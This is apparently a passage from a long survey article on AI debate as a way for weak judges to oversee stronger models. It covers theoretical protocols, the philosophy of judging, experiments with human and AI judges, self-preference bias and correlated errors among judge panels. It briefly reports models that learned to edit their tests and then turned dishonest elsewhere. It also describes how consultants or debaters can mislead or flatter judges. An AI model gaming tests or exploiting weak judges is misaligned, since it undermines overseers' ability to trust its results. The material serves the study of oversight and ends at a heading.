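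The number of readings the judge needs depends on the circuit for her calculation. For a million-bit input, the minimum is around 20, though the paper concludes that this is enough however complex the problem. If the calculation took *n*³ gates, where *n* is the number of input bits, the judge would still need only about 63 readings. But Alice would first have to write down 10¹⁸ values, which would take her more than 30,000 years at a million a second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the number of readings stays so low when the debaters have limited computing power. They also ask what happens when the judge is a language model, since Alice can't write out the judge's calculation if nobody can describe it as a circuit she could follow.

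### Human judgement as an oracle

Many questions have no input bit to look up, and the debate ends with something a person has to decide, such as whether a summary is fair. The theory represents this decision with an oracle, a source that answers any question in one step without revealing how. In the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle stand for human judgement on a particular question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* also lets it stand for search results and sensor readings.

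People do not always give the same answer twice, so the protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* treats the oracle's answers as partly random. The judge consults the oracle only if a debater disputes a step, and then asks the same question repeatedly to estimate how often the answer is yes. The number of repetitions depends on how strongly a small error in one step can affect the final result. If the paper's measure of this effect is 1, the formula requires more than 19 million answers. Proofs often need much wider margins than practice does, so a real system might need far fewer. But the answers must also be independent, which is hard to arrange with people, and averaging cannot remove a mistake that most of them share.

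There is also a limit to how far better rules could reduce the need for the oracle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a minimum number of consultations for arguments that break into subclaims over *d* levels. To be right with probability 1 − ε, the judge and an honest opponent must together consult the oracle at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ times, where ρ measures how easily mistakes in the subclaims overturn a conclusion. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 consultations. This is more than the 20 or so bits above partly because these debaters cannot always tell which subclaim is false.

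Computer scientists have stronger protocols for sources whose inner workings they can inspect. The paper points out that using these protocols here would require someone to read the code that produces human judgement.

It may be easier to do without an opponent than without an oracle, such as human judgement or a database like the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. It describes ways for a single model to prove its claims to a weak verifier, but these still rely on an oracle. They work if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong, or if its answers follow a simple algebraic formula. The first condition could hold for some questions that people judge, but the second is hard to imagine for human opinion.

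Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that this kind of theory treats human judgements as defining what is correct. It therefore does not separate the fact from the check on it. If the person at the end of the debate misreads 17 as 11, then under the theorem the sixth number is 11, and a debater who foresees the misreading counts as honest.

### Imperfect debaters and well-read judges

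The proof about transcripts concerns perfect players, but real debaters are far from perfect. Suppose an interviewer who has never been to a certain town must decide which of two people grew up there, and she can keep asking them about its streets, shops and teachers. The impostor will probably slip, because he has to invent answers and keep them consistent, while the native only has to remember. But a perfect impostor would describe a consistent imaginary town, and the interviewer could not tell it from the real one.

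A judge who reads only the transcript may therefore do well, but only because these debaters find lying difficult. As they improve, the difference she relies on should shrink. This is a problem for a method meant to supervise models more capable than the judge.

AI judges also bring knowledge to the debate. A model that judges the supersonic question was probably trained on text about supersonic aircraft, so its verdict depends on that text as well as on the transcript. If the history had been different, people would have written different things about it, and the same training process would have produced a judge with a different rule. The proof assumes that the judge's rule stays the same whatever the truth is, so it does not fully apply to such a judge.

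The judge's training does count as an outside check, because the facts affected the text and the text affected the judge, but the quality of that check is uncertain. The judge can't look at its training data again, as someone can with a list. It may have learned the same mistake as the debaters from the same sources, and then its memory will confirm the mistake. Its training data also cannot include a number that someone wrote down this morning. General knowledge might suggest that 17 is more likely than 22, but a judge who relied on that would still give the same verdict on both lists.

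### Who judges the judge?

Someone can ask why a developer trusts a judge's memory, or a person's answer at the end of a debate. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and philosopher of the second century AD, turned this question into a general argument for suspending judgement. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he considers honey that tastes sweet to him but bitter to people with jaundice. Anyone who decides between the two tastes must be either healthy or ill, and so is "a part of the contradiction" (as translated in Project Gutenberg's *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*). The alternative is a judge in no condition at all, neither awake nor asleep and of no particular age, which Sextus considers absurd.

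Nietzsche made much the same objection to Schopenhauer's pure knower but drew a different conclusion. Sextus concluded that, without a neutral referee, we can say how honey appears to each person but not what it is really like. Nietzsche thought we could improve our concept of the honey by learning to use both tastes.

Sextus has another argument, which does not depend on anyone's condition. To prefer one appearance to another, we need a criterion, a standard for telling true from false. The criterion needs a proof, and we need a criterion to tell whether the proof is sound. A person who keeps giving reasons must go on forever, argue in a circle, or stop at an assumption. If they stop at an assumption, Sextus replies that an opponent could just as well assume the opposite. A developer who checks one AI judge with a second has the same three options. She can check the second with a third and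 so on, use the first to check the second, or trust one of them without checking it.

Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. Roderick Chisholm revived it in the twentieth century and saw only three responses, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*. A particularist starts from some truths and uses them to find a method for recognising others. A methodist starts from a method and uses it to find truths. A sceptic thinks that neither starting point is available without the other. Chisholm preferred particularism because it lets people make progress, but he admitted that all three positions beg the question.

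Most researchers on AI debate are particularists in practice. They take an answer key as given and use it to decide which protocols to trust. Someone who trusted a protocol only because of its theorem would be a methodist. That is risky because the theorems rest on assumptions about debaters and judges that researchers can test only on particular cases. Coherentists take a third approach and adjust both the truths they accept and their method until the two fit. For example, a researcher might revise the answer key if a debate convinced her it was wrong. She would need a reason to blame the key and not the debate, so coherentists also have to trust something at the start.

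Anderson's internal reasons can stop the regress only between opponents. If Alice and Bob both accept that numbers in a sum have to add up, neither will ask for a proof of it, and they can use it to settle other things. But the encyclopedia distinguishes between lacking reasons that an opponent would accept and lacking good reasons at all, and internal reasons address only the first problem. Beliefs that both sides share may never be examined. In the debate over the list, both sides agreed that the fifth number was 6, so the judge never looked it up. If it had been 7, both totals would have been wrong and the debate would not have revealed it.

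Ernest Sosa's response to the problem seems more useful. He thinks a person can know something because a reliable ability produced her belief, even before she can show that the ability is reliable. She can then use what she knows to investigate that ability. On this view, a judge with good eyesight can learn that the sixth number is 17 without first proving that her eyes work. Critics object that using an ability to vindicate itself is circular, and philosophers disagree about whether such circles are harmful. They can be with AI judges, because a judge biased towards long answers may also approve of a long argument that the bias does not exist.

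Checking the list has an advantage over another opinion about the transcript, because the result would have been different if the list had been different. To trust the check, we need to believe that its result depends on the list in this way, not that it is beyond all doubt. This would not satisfy Sextus, who would also want a criterion for trusting eyesight.

### What actual checks leave to judgement

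In Zhang and colleagues' precise version of this requirement, a check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the model responds. In their example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser repeatedly picks a requirement at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap, and compares the times with fixed records.

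Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. Each random check then has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. To keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, the organiser would need to see 59 checks in a row pass, so she would do better to go through the whole list once. With 10,000 requirements, she would need nearly 30,000 random checks. If an opponent had found the broken requirement and pointed it out, she would need only one check. Debate can therefore greatly reduce the amount of checking, provided that the opponent can find the flaw and the organiser has records to check it against.

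The organiser can also make mistakes, so extra checks protect against false claims but give true ones more chances to fail. If she may get one check in 100 wrong, she needs 60 passes in the first case, and a perfect schedule might have only a 55% chance of passing them all.

Proof checkers come closest to removing this kind of error. A program such as Lean reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, however persuasive the proof sounds. But it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a model represents a bank balance as a natural number, it can easily prove that no customer is ever overdrawn. The proof is valid, but a customer who has £3 and withdraws £5 still owes the bank £2, so somebody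 has to read the definitions to catch the error.

Software tests are less thorough, since they run a program only on chosen inputs. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year will pass tests on 2020, 2023 and 2024, but it gives the wrong answer for 2100. A critic can help by suggesting 2100 as a test input, but people still have to decide what the right output is and keep the tests out of the model's reach. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* reports that some models that learned to edit their tests also became dishonest in tasks unrelated to coding.

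Experiments can establish facts that nobody has written down, but only about what the experimenters tested. Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs inhibited cells in a laboratory, but learning whether they would help a patient takes further judgement and eventually trials. Researchers also choose which results to report. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a social scientist who calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups and then writes about the most surprising one. If she tested 100 groups at the usual 5% threshold and none had a real effect, she would still expect about five to look significant. Every figure she reported could be accurate, so a judge who checked it against the data would find nothing wrong without knowing about the other 99 tests.

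Human labels leave the most to judgement, because the check is itself somebody's opinion. How much this matters depends on the question. A customer's answer nearly settles which of two replies she prefers, but an engineer's answer is only evidence about whether a bridge is safe, and a passer-by's is barely even evidence. Breaking an argument into small steps does not always make it easy to label. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each person saw just one step of an argument. Participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A debate can therefore reduce a dispute to one small question and still fail, because the person answering it needed to see the rest of the argument.

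## How well people and AI models judge debates

A judge who is right after 80% of debates may have learned a lot from them, or may already have known most of the answers. Researchers who test debate with a single judge therefore also measure how often the judge is right without help and, usually, after hearing a single consultant.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge never saw the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, and 48% with neither. Human judges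 were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time.

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments for each turn and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges then became more accurate in debates, because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. They became less accurate in consultancies, where it helped a lone consultant mislead them.

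The marked quotations let the judge check what the debaters said. Khan and colleagues limit their finding to debates where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, they point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. In some, only the debaters could read an article, while in others, such as mathematics and logic questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout, but debate clearly improved on their unaided answers only when there was an article they could not read. On text questions without a hidden article, debate helped one of the four judges, made no significant difference to another, and lowered the accuracy of the other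 two, which were the weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters.

Much of the gain in the story experiment therefore probably came from the evidence debaters gave the judges. A judge who already has all the evidence can benefit from a debate only by reasoning better about it.

In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges tended to accept whichever answer a lone consultant chose to defend, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, and also a few more of the right ones.

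### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second copy of that model criticized it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct.

The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 44% because it never catches a mistake. The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy in macro-F1 points. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

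| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

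The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two differences are not. The first gain depends partly on the wording of the instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better under consultancy and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points. The researchers consider this the safer estimate.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. They did so 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected correct solutions about as often. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because rewarding a model for a wrong answer teaches it to produce more like it. Hearing only the proposer's defence had made judges more favourable to its solution, whether or not it was correct.

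Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. One is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage is not enough. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse at checking than the unaided judge, and in the pairing with the smallest judge, it was only 0.7 points better.

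The other condition is that the judge must verify the critic's claims. If a critic says that a calendar program gives the wrong answer for the year 2100, for example, the judge has to work through the program with 2100 as the input, not just note that the proposer denies the error and then side with one of them. The gpt-oss judge did much less checking when there was a critic, as the table shows.

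Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters. A judge that copied a better critic without checking anything would improve too. In the three successful pairings, the judges ended up scoring within 3 points of their critics, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts without the judge. Checking should matter most when a critic has an incentive to mislead, but nobody had trained these critics to win.

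The rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three, and in the story experiment people were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. This is some evidence against the idea that truth emerges from the exchange, since nearly all the benefit came from a single independent objection. However, these experiments did not test the theoretical protocols, in which each round has to narrow the dispute to a smaller claim, because their debaters could say what they liked in later rounds. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals could still be useful in training.

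On the programming problems, the judge still did worse with two independent consultants than with debate, even though using two consultants took more computation. The second consultant added another defence of a solution, while the critic in a debate gave the judge a reason to look for a mistake.

The researchers advise developers to check two conditions for their own models and tasks before using debate: that the judge verifies claims, and that the critic is more accurate than the judge. Anyone can check the first by reading the judge's explanations. Checking the second requires problems with known answers, which the intended uses of debate often lack.

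### Judges who already have an opinion

People often judge a debate with beliefs about its topic already in mind, and Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct those beliefs when they are false. For each of ten topics, they wrote a true general belief and a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft have existed and that they never have. About half of the human judges held the false belief. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

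Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group happened to start lower, so it had more room to improve, and the final figures differ by only about 9 points. Even after a debate, people chose the false statement more than 40% of the time.

More confident people were right more often, though. In a larger sample, which included people who later discussed the question in groups, 61.3% were right after reading the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests they learned something general, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

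Several AI models also judged the debates. The table compares their accuracy with people's when the researchers gave the models no starting belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

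Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy was close to significant (p = .068), meaning that a change at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if debate had no effect. Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so arguments from a persuasive, stronger model may lower its accuracy in any format.

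The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. That is true in most of these cases, but all the AI judges in the table except Gemma-3-4B were still right far more often than people, even when debate made them less accurate. For these questions, a developer would do better to choose Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge than a member of the public, and might do better still by not showing it the debate.

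### Giving an AI judge a false belief

Most of the AI judges already knew about the subjects, so Carro and colleagues also tried to simulate a mistaken judge. They wrote a true or false general belief into the judge's instructions and showed the judge the same debates.

With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The other commercial models became more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 3.5% to 20.2%, but was still wrong about four times in five.

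Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when it started from a false belief, and fell from 92% to 75% when it started from a true one. One likely reason is that every debate included an argument for what the judge already believed, whereas in half of the consultancies the judge heard only the case against it. Carro and colleagues had told the debaters to argue in line with the two general beliefs, so a judge who thought that supersonic aircraft never existed would hear one debater say much the same. An opposing debater can keep a judge from being talked out of a belief, whether it is true or false.

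Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when it has to overturn something they believe. This would fit the results with the science-fiction stories, where AI judges started with no knowledge of the plot. The researchers also suspect that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too weak. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability, and the small open models may be unable to evaluate the arguments. The human results don't fit this explanation well, because people were presumably furthest from the debaters in knowledge and still improved. The researchers call the explanation tentative because they did not directly vary the gap between judge and debaters.

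There are other reasons for caution. Carro and colleagues told the AI judges to answer from their assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them, and the questions required subject knowledge more than long reasoning.

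### Controversial claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a subject on which people hold stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether particular claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less effectively than surgical masks. The debaters had relevant scientific sources, which the judges did not see.

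Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant), a difference the paper emphasises.

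Much of debate's value came from keeping people from switching to wrong answers. About half of the people who started with the right answer changed their minds when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Among mainstream judges, 22.9% of all consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. This protection may have had a downside here too. Among people who were strongly confident at the start, debate corrected only 33.3% of wrong answers, compared with 41.9% for consultancy, though this difference could be due to chance.

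Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas based on the personal details and beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew those details, compared with 69.8% for the same model without a persona. Carro and colleagues, who used similar methods, found no such benefit. They think the difference between the two results may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what the model learned in training. A persona's effect on accuracy seems too unpredictable for a developer to rely on without testing it against known answers.

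### Looking for the crux

Rahman's judges had to weigh two complete cases. Jiang and colleagues hoped to avoid this by having two expert models look for the crux of their disagreement, which may be a premise, a step of reasoning or a smaller question. The models take up to five turns, and in each turn both give a confidence level and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's.

The researchers used only questions on which the two models had disagreed and one of them was right, so choosing between the two answers at random would be correct half the time. The weak judges averaged 19.6% accuracy alone and 49.2% after standard debates. This suggests they learned from the debates which two answers to consider but, on average, nothing about which to prefer.

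The judges contributed little to the rise to 62.1% after collaborative discussion. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of discussions, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases the paper counts. The improvement came from one model persuading the other, and the judge rarely had to check a crux. Always choosing the better model's answer would have given 64.6%, but a developer without an answer key might not know which model was better.

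The judge could not have relied on the models' stated confidence either, because the models were usually highly confident when they kept or adopted a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75 and measured the squared difference from the outcome. A wrong answer scores 0.75², or about 0.56, if given with high confidence and 0.25 if given with medium confidence. The average scores for wrong answers the models kept or adopted were between 0.41 and 0.55.

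The paper calls this an agreement trap when both models settle on the wrong answer. The paper assumes the models are honestly looking for the truth. If both had a reason to prefer the same false answer, or made the same mistake, a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would offer almost no protection. Standard debate at least keeps both answers in front of the judge, and it did slightly better than collaboration when Jiang and colleagues used stronger judges.

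### Do AI judges prefer their own work?

An AI judge may also favour answers because they resemble its own, which researchers call self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model that rates its own work highly may be right.

A judge may prefer its own wrong answer simply because it finds the question difficult. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favours an inferior answer when that answer is its own rather than a similarly inferior one from another model. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one on 40% of hard questions, and prefers an equally capable model's wrong answer on 35%. Its self-preference is then 5 percentage points.

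*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows how much correcting for quality can matter. On average, seven of ten judges rated their own selections above those of other models. But most judges gave high ratings to the models that chose well, and the models that chose badly gave low ratings even to themselves. After correcting for quality, the researchers found no significant self-preference overall. Judges varied considerably, so an individual judge could still be biased.

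AI judges' preference for their own text may extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier findings that judges favour models from the same developer's line, or family, and models that behave similarly. It also cites research linking self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, two Gemini judges rated another company's debaters lower than the debaters' abilities suggested, and the researchers suspected a family preference.

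Carro and Elasky used two copies of the same model as debaters, which prevents a judge from favouring one debater for its model family. But if judges prefer text they find predictable, they may still favour the side that reasons as they would, putting a correct but unfamiliar argument at a disadvantage. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) looks for ways to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of training. Changing the style might make two answers look more alike, but a judge could still favour the one with more familiar reasoning.

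### The judge as one more perspective

Carro and colleagues came close to measuring how much a verdict depends on the judge's perspective by assigning the same model opposite beliefs before it read the same debates. Claude Sonnet 4 was right after 93.4% of debates when it started from the true belief and after 8.1% when it started from the false one. The difference was about 80 points even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that debate corrected most. Someone who knew which belief the judge had been assigned could have predicted most of these verdicts without reading the debates.

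Carro and colleagues instructed the judge models to show something like the flexibility of Nietzsche's objective knower, but the models rarely gave up the false belief. In Anderson's terms, the true side seldom gave them an internal reason that changed the verdict. Such a reason may still have been available, since the debaters did not know what the judge believed and could not choose their arguments to suit. Telling them would help both sides, including the one that wants to flatter a mistaken judge.

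A judge can have opinions and still judge well. The AI judges that did best on Carro and colleagues' questions did so mostly because of what they already knew. Without that knowledge, a judge like Schopenhauer's pure knower would have started at chance and had to rely on the debaters. But a judge also needs the debate to include evidence that can show its opinion is wrong, such as a marked quotation or an input on which a program visibly fails. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the judges had claims of this kind and worked through them.

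Even without an answer key, developers could test whether a judge's verdict depends on its starting belief by showing it the same debate several times, with opposite beliefs in its instructions. If the verdict changes with the belief, the debate has not settled the question for that judge. A verdict that stays the same may mean the arguments were good enough to persuade judges with different beliefs. But all versions of the judge share the same training, and changing the instructions would not remove a mistake learned there.

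## When several AI judges agree

A developer who doubts one AI judge can ask several and follow the majority. Another judge helps only if it is better than chance, and it helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the others. Nietzsche's "more eyes, different eyes" seems to support asking several judges, and so does ordinary experience with second opinions.

### Five witnesses at 60%

Suppose five witnesses to the collision all say that the traffic light was red. Each is right 60% of the time, whatever the colour, and their mistakes are independent. A witness says "red" 60% of the time if the light was red and 40% of the time if it was green, so each report multiplies the odds of red by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If *n* witnesses agree and each is right with probability *p*, they multiply the odds by

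(*p* / (1 − *p*))ⁿ.

If five witnesses who are each right 60% of the time agree that the light was red, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If the odds were even before, the probability that the light was red rises to 88%. For witnesses who are right 50% of the time, the factor is 1, so even a thousand of them agreeing doesn't change the odds. If they are right less than half the time, their agreement is evidence against what they say.

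When witnesses disagree, opposing reports cancel. Splits of 3 to 2 and 51 to 50 each leave a single factor of 1.5, so either is only as much evidence as one witness's report. Large groups help because they usually produce larger margins. The majority is right 68% of the time with five such witnesses and 98% of the time with 101.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved the general result in 1785. His jury theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns majority votes between two options. If voters decide independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's accuracy increases with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

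Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, point out that such theorems assume that one option is objectively correct. The voters do not need a neutral referee, and they can all be partisan as long as their mistakes are independent. However, someone has to know that the voters are better than chance, and their votes alone cannot show this, because judges who are usually wrong can agree as often as judges who are usually right.

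### Can agreement justify a belief by itself?

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. Each report would be weak evidence by itself, but Lewis thought that together they could make the story highly probable, because witnesses who were each making up a story would rarely make up the same one.

For example, suppose one of ten suspects is guilty, and each witness names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise names an innocent suspect at random. One report raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 10% to 20%. Three matching reports raise it to 56%, and five raise it to 86%, although each witness is wrong four times in five. Agreement raises the probability because each witness names the culprit twice as often as a random guess would. If they named the culprit only 10% of the time, five matching reports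 would leave the probability at 10%.

The philosopher Erik Olsson argued in *Against Coherence* that if independent reports are worthless one at a time, their agreement is worthless too. This is a problem for coherentists, who think beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Lewis had accepted that each report needs a little credibility of its own. Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, also proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Which set is more probable can depend on how reliable the witnesses are, and coherence does not measure their reliability.

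Michael Huemer replied that coherentists can reject the independence assumptions behind these proofs. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses, who are either both honest, with a probability of 10%, or both liars who each name an innocent suspect at random. The police learn nothing from one report, because the suspect it names is still 10% likely to be guilty. But if both witnesses name the same suspect, the probability rises to 50%, since two liars would seldom pick the same name.

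So agreement can sometimes be evidence even when no single report is. But Huemer's reply still depends on an assumption about how the witnesses go wrong. If the two liars had settled on a name beforehand, the police would learn nothing from their agreement. AI judges are better than chance on many questions, so they often have the credibility Lewis required, but it is less clear that they choose their wrong answers independently.

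### Questions that mislead most judges

Judges can vote independently on each question and still tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose each AI judge is right 80% of the time on ordinary yes-or-no questions, but only 30% of the time on the 15% of questions that are misleading because they involve a common misconception. One judge is right 72.5% of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 82.5% of the time. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 85%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones.

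More generally, if the typical judge is more often wrong than right on a share *m* of the questions, the accuracy of a large panel approaches

1 − *m*.

The panel converges on an answer to every question, but its answers to the misleading questions are false. The size of the majority may be little help in spotting these errors. In the example, about 80% of a very large panel would support the right answer to an ordinary question, and about 70% would support the wrong answer to a misleading one.

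Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem with a similarly modest conclusion, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. They replaced Condorcet's premise of independence, which real voters are known to violate. In the handbook chapter, they argue that independence and competence are in tension. In the example, the typical judge is competent over all the questions together, but the judges' mistakes are not independent, because they cluster on the misleading questions. Their votes are independent if we consider a single misleading question, but the judges are not competent on that question.

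Even the modest conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Suppose judges are right 99% of the time on the easy 70% of questions and 40% of the time on the hard 30%. One judge is right 81% of the time, but a large panel deciding by majority vote is right only 70% of the time. The panel improves very little on the easy questions, and it gets the hard ones wrong, including the 40% that a single judge would have got right.

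Finding the one judge who is right can do better than majority voting, but only when at least one judge is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) measured how often 67 models all fail on the same question. If every model gets the same 10% of questions wrong, no way of choosing among their answers can be right more than 90% of the time. The paper found questions that every model got wrong in open-ended mathematics, coding and science, but almost none in multiple-choice tests. This was true even when the same difficult science questions were asked in both formats. With 67 models and only a few options, at least one model will often pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often someone on a panel can answer the question.

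*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160, each with ten options, that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

### How much a panel is worth

Statisticians can express this loss of independence as an effective number of judges. The correlation between two judges' errors, *r*, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. For *n* judges with the same correlation between every pair, the effective number is

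*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from survey research. Averaging more judges shrinks their independent errors but not the error they all share. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. Seven judges with a correlation *r* of 0.95 are equivalent to 7/6.7, or about 1.04, independent judges. Adding more judges could never raise this above 1/*r*, or about 1.05.

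When the same model judges a question several times, its errors can be highly correlated. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose the better of two answers in a test designed to mislead them. The errors of repeated votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

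*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a more varied panel of nine models from seven families. In three of the tests, the judges decided how two sentences are related or which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and the majority view of 100 people was the answer key. In a fourth, they chose the better of two replies. On the first test, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and with the accuracy predicted for independent judges with similar individual error rates.

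| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How are two sentences related? (first collection) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| How are two sentences related? (second collection) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which hypothesis is more plausible? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which reply is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A developer needs an answer key to identify the best judge, so without a key she might still prefer the panel to a judge chosen at random. But unanimity should reassure her less than the jury theorem suggests. On the first test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

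People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the panel's mistakes may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not share. This does not explain the whole result, because even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones. By a rougher calculation, Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4 and 5.8 independent judges on the same three tests. Asking the models to reason before they answered made the problem slightly worse, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

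### Mistakes shared across companies

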